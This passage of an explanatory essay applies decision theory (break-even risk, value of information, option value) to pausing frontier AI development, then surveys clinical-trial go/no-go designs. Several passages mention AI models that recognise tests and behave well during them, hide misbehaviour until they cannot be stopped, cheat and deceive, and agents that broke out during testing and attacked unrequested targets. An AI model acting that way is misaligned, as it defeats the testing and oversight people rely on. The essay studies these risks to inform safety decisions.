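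Carlsmith also calls it a "morally glaring omission" to ignore future people. For humanity as a whole, the risk of waiting is that something other than AI, such as an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war, destroys civilisation in the meantime. Carlsmith puts this risk at roughly 0.1% a year. If a controllable superintelligence would eliminate it, a false pause of one year loses 0.1% of humanity's future in expectation, while a false continue loses all of it. The break-even probability is therefore about 0.1%. The threshold stays above zero even when future people are given great weight, because a disaster during the pause would destroy the same future.

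By this estimate, delay is worthwhile as long as each year reduces the risk from AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight future people receive. Carlsmith thinks safety research could easily achieve that for several years, though perhaps not for decades. The earlier *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) takes a similar approach and suggests that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few percent, and that people who care only about their own survival should accept more.

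Carlsmith's estimate assumes that the world could start and end a slowdown rationally and without side effects. Carlsmith worries that, in practice, an international regime would concentrate power or give up ground to authoritarian governments. Either would add to *D*, but nobody has a good estimate of how much.

### How probable is an uncontrollable model?

Published estimates differ widely, partly because they refer to different events. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed thousands of AI researchers about the chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. According to its *FAQ*, the median answer was 5% for most versions of the question and 10% for one. Only some versions had a 100-year limit. In February 2026, the median estimate among 59 leaders and thinkers on AI safety and existential risk was 25% for human extinction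 or permanent disempowerment before 2100. People who expect a catastrophe are more likely to choose that line of work, so their median is weak evidence of what experts in general believe.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports criticism that the 2023 survey's framing inflated the answers. AI Impacts replies that four differently worded questions produced similar results. This suggests that the exact wording had little effect, but all four questions asked about something like extinction, so they could share any bias from that framing.

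Forecasts for smaller disasters are far higher. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting tournaments, gave 70%. An event of that size would be far less severe than a loss of control over humanity's future.

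*p* refers to one particular model, so none of these numbers is an estimate of it. If a 5% risk were spread evenly over the next fifty frontier models, each would carry about 0.1%, and a 25% risk would come to about 0.6% per model. Both are below the 1% threshold in the example, so a developer could be very worried about AI in general and still continue with the next model. An even spread is unlikely, however, because early models may be too weak to escape anyone's control, which would concentrate the risk in a few later ones. A model can also be uncontrollable without causing a catastrophe, so *p* may be higher than any estimate of catastrophe suggests. The 5% in the example is therefore an assumption about one model and does not come from the surveys.

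### Rules that do without a probability

Nobody can measure *p*, so some people would rather not base the decision on it. One rule that doesn't use *p* is maximin, which chooses the action whose worst outcome is least bad. With *D* = 1 and *L* = 99, the worst outcome of continuing is a loss of 99 and the worst outcome of pausing is a loss of 1, so the developer pauses, even if the chance of an uncontrollable model is one in a billion.

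Under minimax regret, the developer compares each outcome with the best achievable in the same circumstances, and chooses the action with the smallest maximum shortfall, or regret. In the example, the largest regret is 99 for continuing and 1 for pausing, so the developer again pauses. With two actions and two possibilities, this amounts to treating *p* as one half, because the developer continues only if *D* is greater than *L*.

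The two rules can lead to different decisions, as they do with Bostrom's figures. Launching superintelligence leads to either 1,400 years of life or none, and never launching leads to 40 whether or not a launch would have succeeded. Under maximin, the developer doesn't launch, because the worst outcome of launching is no years of life and 40 is better. Under minimax regret, the developer launches, because a failed launch loses 40 years but forgoing a successful one loses 1,360.

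A catastrophic precautionary principle is narrower than maximin. It requires precautions against any credible threat of catastrophe, unless the precautions could cause something comparably bad. A threat is credible if it has some evidence or a plausible mechanism behind it, even without an estimate of its probability. Here, a loss of 99 counts as a catastrophe and a loss of 1 does not. The table applies all four rules to the running example and to a variant in which *p* is 0.5%.

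| Rule | *p* = 5% | *p* = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Least expected loss | Pause (4.95 against 0.95) | Continue (0.495 against 0.995) |
| Maximin | Pause (99 against 1) | Pause (99 against 1) |
| Minimax regret | Pause (99 against 1) | Pause (99 against 1) |
| Catastrophic precaution | Pause | Pause, if the threat is still credible |

At 5%, the choice of rule makes no difference. The choice matters only when the developer thinks *p* is below the break-even probability but does not trust its estimate.

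### The objection that precaution forbids everything

Pausing can also end in disaster. During the pause, a pandemic might break out that a controllable model would have helped to stop, at a loss of 99. Continuing and pausing then each have a worst loss of 99 and a largest regret of 99, so they tie under both maximin and minimax regret. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made this objection to strong precautionary principles in general. He argued that every option carries risk, so a principle that forbids risky actions forbids all of them, including doing nothing. Bostrom makes a related point about AI, that there is no "risk-free baseline" to return to, and compares building superintelligence to surgery on a patient who will otherwise die.

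Defenders of precaution can reply that it was meant only for some decisions. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, drawing on John Rawls, would use maximin only where reliable probabilities are unavailable, some options have unacceptable outcomes, and people care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees. The first two conditions plausibly hold for frontier AI. Bostrom disputes the third, since someone dying of a disease that AI might cure cares a great deal about the possible gain. The third condition is easier to accept for a pause of a few months than for a permanent ban.

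Another reply is to compare the two disasters and guard against the likelier one. If the chance of a pandemic or similar disaster during a one-year pause is Carlsmith's 0.1%, the expected loss from pausing rises from 0.95 to about 1.05, still far below the 4.95 from continuing. This answers the objection, but it requires the probabilities that precaution was supposed to make unnecessary.

A developer can also work with a range for *p*, and choose the action whose highest expected loss across the range is smallest. If *p* could be anywhere from 0.5% to 20%, the expected loss could be as high as 19.8 from continuing but no more than about 1 from pausing, so the developer would pause. If the evidence narrowed the range to between 0.1% and 0.5%, the highest expected loss would be about 0.5 from continuing and 1 from pausing, so the developer would continue. Under maximin, it would stay paused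 until the chance of an uncontrollable model was exactly zero.

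## The value of testing or waiting before deciding

A developer can run another test or wait for more evidence before deciding whether to continue or pause. This is worthwhile only if the result might change the decision and improve it enough to justify the time and money spent.

In the running example (*p* = 5%, *D* = 1, *L* = 99), a developer with no further evidence pauses, because it expects to lose 0.95 by pausing and 4.95 by continuing.

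### Perfect information

The method for valuing evidence comes from statistical decision theory. In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) divided the expected loss from an experiment into the loss from running it and the expected loss from choosing wrongly afterwards. Adding the two requires a common unit, which for a clinic director testing a new drug might be the number of patients cured. Ronald Howard of Stanford University followed in 1966 with what *The Value of Information in War* calls Information Value Theory. Howard imagined a clairvoyant who could reveal the unknown quantity, and asked how much a decision-maker should pay to learn it.

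The answer is the expected value of perfect information (EVPI). Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, define it as the expected loss from the best choice available now, minus the expected loss when the decider knows everything before choosing. If *a* is the action, *θ* the true state of the model and ℓ the loss, then

EVPI = minₐ E[ℓ(*a*, *θ*)] − E[minₐ ℓ(*a*, *θ*)]

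In the first term, the developer picks one action for both states, and the best it can do is to pause and lose 0.95. In the second, it picks the right action for each state and loses nothing. Therefore

EVPI = 0.95 − 0 = 0.95

No test can be worth more than perfect information, so the developer should never give up more than 0.95 units to run one. That value comes entirely from the 95% chance of learning that the model is controllable, which would spare the developer a needless pause. Learning that the model is uncontrollable would be worth nothing, because the developer was going to pause anyway. Jackson and colleagues make the general point that information has value only if it could change a decision.

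Perfect information is worth most when the choice is close. Its value peaks at 0.99 when *p* is 1%, the break-even probability, and falls to 0.5 when *p* is 50%.

### Imperfect tests

Real tests make mistakes. The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is the expected loss that one particular test would avoid. If *Z* is the result of the test, then

EVSI = minₐ E[ℓ(*a*, *θ*)] − E*_Z_*[minₐ E[ℓ(*a*, *θ*) | *Z*]]

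In the last term, the developer sees the result, revises *p* and takes the better action. The formula averages the developer's loss over all possible results.

Suppose a test flags 90% of uncontrollable models and 10% of controllable ones. The table applies it to 1,000 models, each with a 5% chance of being uncontrollable.

| | Uncontrollable | Controllable | Total | Share uncontrollable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
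| Flagged | 45 | 95 | 140 | 32% |
| Passed | 5 | 855 | 860 | 0.58% |
| All models | 50 | 950 | 1,000 | 5% |

The developer pauses after a flag, because 32% is far above the break-even probability of 1%, and continues after a pass, because 0.58% is below it. It loses 5 × 99 = 495 units by continuing with 5 uncontrollable models and another 95 by pausing 95 controllable ones, for a total of 590 units, or 0.59 per model. Without the test it would lose 0.95 per model, so the test is worth 0.95 − 0.59 = 0.36 units per model.

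If the test flags only 80% of uncontrollable models, ten of them pass, along with the same 855 controllable models. The chance that a passing model is uncontrollable is then 10/865, or 1.16%. This is still above 1%, so the developer should pause whatever the result, which leaves its expected loss at 0.95 and means the test has no value. If the developer continued after a pass, it would lose 990 units on the ten uncontrollable models and 95 on the flagged controllable ones. That averages 1.085 per model, compared with 0.95 for pausing without a test.

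For a developer that would otherwise pause, both results follow from one formula. Let *m* be the share of uncontrollable models that the test misses and *f* the share of controllable models that it wrongly flags. The test is worth

(1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)*D* − *pmL*

or zero if this is negative. The first part is the loss from needless pauses that the test prevents, and the second is the loss from false continues that it allows. The better test gives 0.855 − 0.495 = 0.36, and the worse one gives 0.855 − 0.99, which is negative. With these figures, a test has no value until it misses fewer than about 17% of uncontrollable models.

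Two tests that are each worthless alone can be valuable together. If the developer runs two different tests that each flag 80% of uncontrollable models, and their mistakes are independent, only 2 of the 50 uncontrollable models pass both, along with about 770 controllable ones. The risk after two passes is therefore 0.26%, so the developer can continue, and the pair of tests is worth 0.57. Independence is a strong assumption, because a model that recognises one test and behaves well during it may also recognise the other, in which case the second pass adds very little evidence of control.

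The value of a test also depends on what the developer believed beforehand. At *p* = 0.5%, the developer would continue without a test and lose 0.495 in expectation. The weaker test, which had no value at 5%, would be worth about 0.30, because a flag would raise the estimated risk to nearly 4% and make the developer pause. Even a mediocre test can give an optimistic developer reason to pause, but a worried developer needs a much better one to justify continuing.

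Raiffa and Schlaifer noted that people with different starting opinions will often reach the same decision after seeing a large sample. But they insisted that when each round of sampling is costly, or only one is possible, whether to sample at all depends critically on the initial probability. They concluded that the decision-maker has an "unavoidable responsibility" to choose that probability, however thin the evidence. A developer that refuses to estimate *p* therefore has no principled way to decide how much testing is enough.

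### Waiting before an irreversible step

The developer loses value if it holds back a controllable model during testing. Suppose a full pause would last a year and the 90% test takes two months. The developer then loses a sixth of a unit on each of the 855 controllable models that pass, which reduces the value of the test from 0.36 to about 0.22. A five-month test would barely be worth running.

Still, waiting can be right even when continuing is better than pausing under the break-even formula. At *p* = 0.5%, the expected loss is 0.495 if the developer continues at once, 0.995 if it pauses for a year, and about 0.30 if it waits two months for the test and then decides. This assumes that going ahead with the model is irreversible and that an uncontrollable model does no harm during the test.

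With these figures, the developer should continue at once if *p* is below about 0.3%, pause without testing if *p* is above about 7%, and test first if *p* is in between. When the developer has to decide now, the threshold for continuing is 1%, more than three times as high.

Waiting is so attractive because the harm comes all at once and is permanent, so a test result that arrives afterwards is too late to prevent it. Suppose instead that the harm from an uncontrollable model built up evenly over the year and stopped as soon as the developer shut it down. At *p* = 0.5%, a developer that continued during the test and stopped if the model failed would lose about 0.21, less than it would lose by waiting.

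Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value". Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that someone considering an irreversible development, such as building on wild land, should demand more than a positive expected benefit if they will learn more later. Claude Henry reached a similar conclusion the same year. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the idea to business in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). They compared the opportunity to invest with a financial option, which is valuable while its owner holds it and disappears when the owner uses it. A firm that builds a factory today gives up the chance to see next year's prices before deciding.

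In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) apply this reasoning to AI. In their model, a company can raise the level of a technology but never lower it. If the company holds back this year, it can still stop at a low level if bad news arrives next year, but it gives up whatever it would have gained in the meantime if the technology turns out to be good. They use the model to argue for a cap on how fast a technology may scale.

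Option value can also favour continuing if a pause would give a careless rival a permanent lead. The developer then has to compare that loss with the value of the evidence it would gain by pausing. A delay has option value only if the developer will learn something during it and can still act on what it learns.

### Learning by waiting

Sometimes evidence accumulates whether or not anyone uses the technology. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology might lead to a disaster, such as mass disinformation or AI-assisted cyberattacks. If it does, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back.

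Let *μ* be the probability that the technology will ever cause a disaster, and *λ* the rate at which the disaster arrives if there is going to be one. While nothing happens, *μ* changes at the rate

d*μ*/d*t* = −*λμ*(1 − *μ*)

Over a quiet period of length *t*, the odds of a disaster, *μ*/(1 − *μ*), fall to e^(−*λt*) times their initial value. A sector should switch when its immediate gain exceeds *μ* × *λ* × *η* times the loss from being stuck, where *η* is the probability that it cannot switch back. As *μ* falls, more sectors should switch, starting with those that have the least to lose.

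In a numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% chance of a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors using the new technology cannot switch back, and the damage is one to five times the sector's output. If the technology raises annual growth from 2% to 2.6%, it should ideally take about 40 years to spread to every sector. If it raises growth to 3.8%, it should take almost 60. Adoption should be slower when progress is faster because the damage grows with the technology's capabilities, and because a short delay matters less when most of the benefits lie far in the future.

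The decades in this example are not a forecast for AI, but they show how little a short wait may teach. Under the example's equation, six months without a disaster would lower the chance of one from 20% to 19.6%, and 20 such years would still leave it at about 8%. A six-month pause can achieve much more than that only if researchers learn faster than they would by simply waiting. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume, for simplicity, that society learns equally fast however widely it uses the technology. They acknowledge that early use might speed up learning, which could justify trying the technology in a few sectors first.

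### Learning by doing

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes the opposite assumption, that harm comes to light only through use. There are two periods, and a planner chooses what share *x* of the economy adopts AI in the first. If AI is harmful, the planner finds out with probability *x*. If no harm appears, the probability of harm falls from *μ* to

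*μ*(1 − *x*) / [*μ*(1 − *x*) + 1 − *μ*]

With no adoption, *x* is zero and the planner learns nothing. With full adoption, silence proves that AI is safe.

Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period and, if harmful, damage of 10, and the two periods count equally. A planner who could learn nothing would adopt AI only if *μ*, the probability that it is harmful, were below 10%. Now let *μ* be 15% and adoption be reversible. Adopting everywhere has an expected loss of 0.5 in the first period (1 − 0.15 × 10). It also reveals whether AI is harmful, so the planner keeps AI in the second period only if it is safe, which gives an expected gain of 0.85. The gain exceeds the loss, and full adoption is worthwhile for any *μ* up to about 18%.

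If the planner cannot reverse adoption, finding out that AI is harmful no longer helps the places already using it, but it still prevents further spread. A partial trial is therefore best when the decision is close. With the same benefit and damage, the chance to learn lowers the best starting level of adoption from 100% to about 64% for a planner with *μ* at 8%, and raises it from zero to about 45% for one with *μ* at 11%.

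The table shows how learning affects adoption in the first period. An optimist is a planner who would adopt AI based on current beliefs, and a pessimist is one who would not. Gans calls learning by waiting "lab learning" because the evidence comes without using AI in the wider economy.

| How evidence arrives | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By doing | Faster | Slower for an optimist, faster for a mild pessimist |
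| By waiting | No effect | Slower for an optimist, no effect for a pessimist |

Learning, whether by waiting or by doing, favours delay only when the step is hard to undo. Learning by doing has the further condition that the planner would otherwise have rushed in.

Gans was writing about job losses, misinformation and cybersecurity, and the case for faster adoption depends on harms of that size. With losses like those in the running example, losing control of a model during a trial would be a very bad way to learn that it is uncontrollable. Laboratory tests, however, work best when conditions in the laboratory match those outside, as they roughly do for building materials, and worst when the outcome depends on how people respond. An AI system that behaves differently under test creates the same mismatch.

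Frontier development involves both kinds of learning. Researchers cannot study a model's behaviour before someone trains it, so even a laboratory test requires some doing. Training is fairly reversible if the model stays contained, because the company can delete the weights, but publishing the weights is irreversible. Small, contained trials before wide use provide some of the benefit of learning by doing while limiting the harm a mistake can do. Koh and Sanguanmoo add that the two kinds of learning can depend on each other, because some side effects appear only after a technology has run at a given scale for long enough.

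### When no news is good news

Months of use without an incident are also evidence. In *Breakdowns*, Keller and Rady (2015) study how long someone should keep trying a machine that may be unreliable. Their example is the lithium-ion aircraft battery, which Airbus dropped from its A350 in favor of the older nickel-cadmium type after suspected battery fires on Boeing's 787.

In the simplest version, a good machine never breaks down and a bad one breaks down at rate *λ*. One breakdown proves that the machine is bad, and the user permanently returns to a safe alternative. Each day the machine runs without breaking down makes the user slightly more confident that it is good. Acemoglu and Lensman use the same equation for learning, but here the user learns only while running the machine.

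Let *s* be the yearly cost of the safe machine, *h* the cost of a breakdown and *r* the interest rate. A single user should try the risky machine if the probability that it is bad is below

(*r* + *λ*)*s* / [(*rh* + *s*)*λ*]

Suppose a bad machine breaks down once a year on average, each breakdown costs 10, the safe machine costs 1 a year and the interest rate is 5%. The cut-off is then 70%, but it would be only 10% if the user had to commit to one machine permanently. The difference comes from the option value of being able to switch after a breakdown.

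Using a system and watching for breakdowns is a low-risk way to gather evidence only if the first breakdown would be mild. When a battery fails, or a model misbehaves in a well-sealed test, it is reasonable to assume that the harm will be small and that people can then switch to an alternative. After a permanent loss of control, there may be no alternative left.

It may take a long time to learn whether a model is controllable. A developer that starts with a 5% probability that its model is uncontrollable needs the odds to fall by a factor of about five to reach 1%. If an uncontrollable model would visibly misbehave once a year on average, this takes about 20 months without an incident. If it would misbehave once a month, it takes about seven weeks. If it would behave well until it could no longer be stopped, no period without incidents is long enough, because a controllable model would look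 the same during that time.

A developer above the cut-off should not experiment, because it would still be too pessimistic to continue after a short period without a breakdown, and a breakdown would only confirm its decision to stop. The 80% test is worthless because its result would not change the decision either.

Keller and Rady also consider several users who can watch one another. They assume that the machines are either all good or all bad, so everyone learns from one user's breakdown. Amodei reasons similarly about the break-out of OpenAI's agents in July 2026. He argues that every frontier company should act as if the incident had been its own, because milder ones have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. The inference is weaker than it is for the machines in Keller and Rady's model, because companies train their models differently, but a rival's incident is still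 evidence. A company that counts only its own months without an incident will be overconfident.

### Information and protection

A developer can use a pause to run new tests, which provide information that changes what it believes about the model. It can also use the pause to add protection by changing the model or its surroundings, for example by retraining the model or limiting what it can reach.

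Information helps the developer only by letting it treat riskier and safer models differently. It does not lower the average risk. With the 90% test, 14% of models fail and have a 32% chance of being uncontrollable, while 86% pass and have a 0.58% chance, so the weighted average is still 5%. Protection lowers the average risk or the loss when something goes wrong. If the developer restricted the model's access enough to reduce *L* from 99 to 9, the break-even probability would rise from 1% to 10%. The developer could then continue at 5%, with an expected loss of 0.45, without learning anything new about the model.

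Koh and Sanguanmoo treat protection separately from learning. In their model, a harmful technology can become safe over time as researchers find remedies or institutions adapt. They assume this happens no faster, and perhaps more slowly, when the technology operates on a larger scale. This is a further reason to go slowly, even if we learn nothing by waiting.

Gans finds that protection and learning by doing can substitute for each other, because a planner that can limit the harm has less need to learn whether it will occur. The running example partly supports this. Reducing *L* to 9 lowers the value of perfect information from 0.95 to 0.45, but it raises the value of the 80% test from 0 to about 0.27, because the developer can now tolerate the test's mistakes. A company with only weak tests should therefore also work on containment, because better containment makes those tests useful.

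A developer that retrains a model after a bad test result needs another test to find out whether the repair worked. If the developer keeps adjusting the model until it passes the same test, the model may only have learned to pass that test.

### What the extra time is for

Amodei's objection to a pause in 2023 was that researchers could learn little about dangerous models from the weak ones of that year. He compares studying those weak models to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Models in 2026 do cheat, deceive and carry out cyberattacks, and he calls them "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong.

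In effect, Amodei claims that a month of waiting now yields far more information and protection than a month did in 2023. The claim about information is plausible. Researchers can now investigate why the agents that broke out in July attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, which they could not have done with GPT-4. In June 2026, a month before the break-out, Koh and Sanguanmoo also judged the 2023 call for a pause premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and continued scaling had taught people a great deal.

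However, hindsight is a poor way to judge a decision. In 2023 nobody knew how soon dangerous capabilities would arrive, so a pause might have been a sensible precaution even though the next three years went fairly well. Those years are also mainly evidence about the models that existed at the time, and much weaker evidence about models capable enough to take over computer networks.

Amodei also leaves out the other purpose of the 2023 letter, which was to give regulators and auditors time to organise. The governance tools that AI companies' employees were still asking for in July 2026 could have been three years further along. Amodei gives public deliberation as a reason to slow down now, and the public could have used more time in 2023 too.

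A more awkward objection is that a developer could always use this argument to put off a pause, because the next generation of models will always be more informative than the present one. In 2028, the models of 2026 may look too primitive to be informative. Waiting for more informative models also means studying more dangerous ones, as OpenAI discovered when its agents escaped during testing. The best time to pause is when models are capable enough to show the relevant failures but still weak enough to contain. Amodei's case for acting now is persuasive if current models are in that range, but nobody can be sure how long models will stay in it.

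The benefit also depends on how long the work takes. If Lifland is right that it needs many years, then after the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for, researchers might know in detail how their models go wrong but still not know how to prevent it. That knowledge would give the developer a reason not to resume, but it would help only if the developer could stay paused.

Finally, a pause produces evidence only if the research continues. Halting all work with a new model would stop the experiments Amodei wants to do. The developer could instead stop training successors to the model while safety researchers keep access to it in a secure setting, which would give them time to study it before a stronger one replaced it. The developer would also have to assign staff and computing power to the research, because researchers will learn little if they can't run experiments.

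## Go/no-go decisions in clinical drug development

Drug companies also test products that might do serious harm, and they discover many of the dangers only by giving the drug to people. They therefore work in stages, starting with a few people and adding more only if the results are good enough. A gate separates each stage from the next, and development cannot pass it without a new decision. The early stages are small because of the value of information. A cheap trial is worth running first if its result could end the project before the company pays for an expensive one.

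### The phases and who can stop a trial

Researchers first study a drug in cells and animals. *Phase 0 trials/ Intra-Target-Microdosing (ITM) and the lung*, a review of early drug testing, describes the three phases of human trials that follow. Phase I mainly tests safety, by giving increasing doses to a small number of people, generally healthy volunteers. Phase II uses small trials in patients with the disease to look for signs that the drug works and to find a suitable dose. Phase III tests the chosen dose on many more patients, often several thousand, usually against a placebo or an existing treatment. If the benefits appear to outweigh the harms, the company applies to a regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for permission to sell the drug.

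Several parties can stop a trial. Participants may leave at any time, the doctors running it can stop giving the drug, and the company can end the project. An ethics committee can withdraw its approval, and the FDA can impose a clinical hold. In the United States, a company may begin a small first trial in humans 30 days after applying unless the FDA objects, but it may not sell the drug until the FDA approves it.

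Most drugs fail. In *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, Chancellor (2024) calculated success rates for 2014–23 from 10,954 development programmes, each for one drug and one disease. The last column shows how many of 1,000 programmes would remain after each stage.

| Stage | Success rate | Programmes left of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 47.3% | 473 |
| Phase II | 28.0% | 132 |
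| Phase III | 55.0% | 73 |
| Regulatory review | 91.8% | 67 |

Passing phases I and II is weak evidence that a drug works, since nearly half of the programmes that reach phase III fail there.

The overall rate of 6.7% is lower than the 10.4% found in a similar analysis published in 2014. Roland (2026) reports in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* that industry-wide success rates did not change between 2024 and 2025. Large companies do better on a different measure. In *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025) compared the number of drugs that 18 companies tested between 2006 and 2022 with the number that the FDA approved, and found an average success rate of 14.3%. They counted each drug once, even if the company tested it for several diseases.

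A falling success rate at an early gate can be a good sign. Phase I success fell from over 75% in 2006–08 to below 40% in 2021–23, which Chancellor attributes partly to companies looking for signs of benefit sooner and dropping weak drugs before the larger trials. This can't be the whole explanation, because earlier screening should have raised success rates in phases II and III, and those fell too.

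### Raising the dose

In a phase I cancer trial, investigators look for the highest dose that patients can safely take. The participants are usually patients for whom other treatments have failed. Investigators watch for dose-limiting toxicity, a side effect serious enough to disrupt normal life and need treatment. The commonest method is the 3+3 design:

1. Treat three patients at the current dose.
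2. If none has a dose-limiting toxicity, move up to the next dose and start again.
3. If one has, treat three more at the same dose. Move up if none of the new patients has a toxicity, and otherwise stop.
4. If two or three of the first three patients have one, stop.

The investigators then usually recommend the dose below the one at which they stopped.

Let *q* be the share of patients for whom a dose is toxic. Investigators move up if the first three patients are all unharmed, or if exactly one is harmed and the next three are not. The probability of moving up is therefore

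(1 − *q*)³ + 3*q*(1 − *q*)² × (1 − *q*)³

If a dose is toxic to 30% of patients, investigators would go past it about 49% of the time (0.343 + 0.441 × 0.343 = 0.494).

| Share of patients harmed | 10% | 20% | 30% | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of moving up | 91% | 71% | 49% | 17% | 3% |

The rule is good at catching very toxic doses but poor at telling moderately toxic ones apart, because three or six patients provide little information. If one of three patients has a toxicity, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 0.8% to 90.6% (Jaki, Clive and Weir, 2013, *Principles of dose finding studies in cancer*).

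The design still protects patients in practice, partly because people can stop a trial before the rule requires it. In *A phase I study of pazopanib in combination with escalating doses*, Chow, Santana-Davila and colleagues (2017) combined a cancer drug with radioactive iodine. The first patient had a dose-limiting toxicity, so they enlarged the first group from three patients to six. They then abandoned the combination because other patients had serious blood-related side effects and few new patients were joining.

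The 3+3 design also wastes information by ignoring results from other doses, while the continual reassessment method uses all the results so far. Investigators choose a target, such as a dose toxic to 25% of patients, and describe in advance how they expect toxicity to rise with dose. After each group, they update this estimate and give the next group the dose that now seems closest to the target.

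A simplified version of the method has two possible curves. On the mild curve, three doses are toxic to 5%, 10% and 25% of patients; on the harsh curve, to 10%, 25% and 50%. The investigators think the curves equally likely and treat three patients at the middle dose, one of whom has a toxic reaction. This result is 1.7 times as probable on the harsh curve, so the probability of that curve rises from 50% to 63%. The estimated toxicity of the three doses is now 8%, 20% and 41%. The middle dose's estimate is closest to 25%, so the next patients also receive that dose. The investigators have also learned something about the highest dose without giving it to anyone. The real method works the same way but allows for a continuous range of curves.

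The Bayesian optimal interval design (BOIN) needs calculation only beforehand. Ananthakrishnan, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *An overview of the BOIN design and its current extensions*, give its two boundaries. If φ is the target toxicity rate, φ₁ a rate low enough to make the dose too weak and φ₂ a rate that is clearly too high, the boundaries are

λₑ = log[(1 − φ₁)/(1 − φ)] / log[φ(1 − φ₁)/(φ₁(1 − φ))]

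λ_d = log[(1 − φ)/(1 − φ₂)] / log[φ₂(1 − φ)/(φ(1 − φ₂))]

By default, φ₁ is 0.6φ and φ₂ is 1.4φ, where φ is the target toxicity rate. With a target of 25%, the escalation boundary λₑ is 19.7% and the de-escalation boundary λ_d is 29.8%. Investigators raise the dose if the share of patients harmed at the current dose is at or below λₑ, lower it if the share is above λ_d and otherwise keep it the same. They would therefore raise the dose after one toxicity in six patients (17%), keep it after two in nine (22%) and lower it after one in three (33%). They also abandon a dose, and every higher one, if at least three patients have taken it and the probability that its toxicity rate exceeds the target is above 95%. Four toxicities in six patients would meet this threshold, but two in three would fall just short.

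These designs find the right dose more often, though some of them expose more patients to high doses. *Changing the Paradigm for the Treatment and Development of New Therapies*, a paper on a kidney disease, reports 10,000 simulated trials of four doses that were toxic to 0%, 30%, 40% and 60% of patients. The target was 30%. Continual reassessment led to the correct dose in 62% of trials, compared with 35% for the 3+3 design. It led to one of the two excessively toxic doses in 27% of trials, compared with 15% for 3+3. The 3+3 design more often ended at the lowest dose, which was harmless but probably ineffective. *BE-BOIN*, a comparison of newer variants, found that a version of continual reassessment overdosed about four more patients per trial than a version of BOIN with similar accuracy.

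In 2021, the FDA designated the Bayesian optimal interval (BOIN) design fit for purpose in dose finding. Investigators still used the 3+3 design in 74% of the phase I cancer trials covered by *Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology*, a review of studies from 2020 to 2022, down from 88% in an earlier review. Jaki and colleagues suspect the 3+3 design remains in use only because it is simple to explain. Simplicity has some value in a safety rule, because a nurse or an outside auditor can then check whether the investigators followed it.

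### Ending a trial of a drug that does not work

In phase II, a company wants to find out quickly if a drug is useless, so that few patients take it and the money can go elsewhere. In 1989, the statistician Richard Simon published trial designs that do this with a single early check.

Suppose a cancer drug is not worth pursuing if it shrinks tumours in only 10% of patients, but would be promising at 30%. One of Simon's designs has these steps:

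1. Treat 10 patients. If no more than one responds, stop.
2. Otherwise, treat 19 more. Continue development only if at least 6 of the 29 patients respond.

If the true response rate is 10%, the chance of no more than one response in the first 10 patients is 0.9¹⁰ + 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ = 0.736, so almost three quarters of trials of useless drugs stop after 10 patients. These trials treat an average of 10 + 0.264 × 19, or about 15, patients, and only 4.7% of such drugs advance to further development. If the true rate is 30%, the drug advances to further development 80.5% of the time.

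A trial without the early check would need 25 patients for about the same chance of recognising a good drug. On average, the two-stage design enrols about 10 fewer patients when the drug is useless and about one more when it is good. However, bad luck in the first 10 patients ends the trial for 15% of good drugs.

### Go, consider or stop

Before paying for a phase III trial, a company needs to know how good the drug has to be. A target product profile sets out the benefit, safety and commercial standards that the finished drug should meet. It may give two values for the main effect: a target that would make the drug competitive and a minimum below which nobody would want it.

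Richard Lalonde and colleagues at Pfizer described a decision rule with these two values in 2007, and Paul Frewer and colleagues at AstraZeneca developed the approach further in 2016. *Adaptive Biomarker‐Based Design for Early Phase Clinical Trials* gives a version for response rates:

- Stop if the probability that the drug reaches the target is at or below a low limit.
- Go if the probability that it exceeds the minimum is at or above a high limit.
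- Otherwise, consider what to do.

Take a trial of 20 patients with a minimum response rate of 20% and a target of 30%. The company will go if it is at least 80% sure that the drug exceeds the minimum, and stop if the chance of reaching the target is no more than 10%. If it regarded every response rate as equally likely beforehand, the results lead to these decisions:

| Patients who respond | Chance that the rate exceeds 20% | Chance that it exceeds 30% | Decision |
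|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37% | 9% | Stop |
| 4 | 59% | 20% | Consider |
| 5 | 77% | 36% | Consider |
| 6 | 89% | 55% | Go |

In the middle zone, the evidence neither triggers a pause nor justifies going ahead. A company might respond by treating more patients, looking at side effects or comparing the drug with its other projects. These are sensible responses, but if the plan does not say what happens next, managers who want to continue a favourite project can treat a "consider" result as a "go".

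The two conditions can also conflict. A large trial might show with near certainty that the response rate is about 25%, above the minimum but below the target. The drug then meets both the go condition and the stopping condition, so the plan must specify which takes priority. In the version above, the company checks the stopping condition first.

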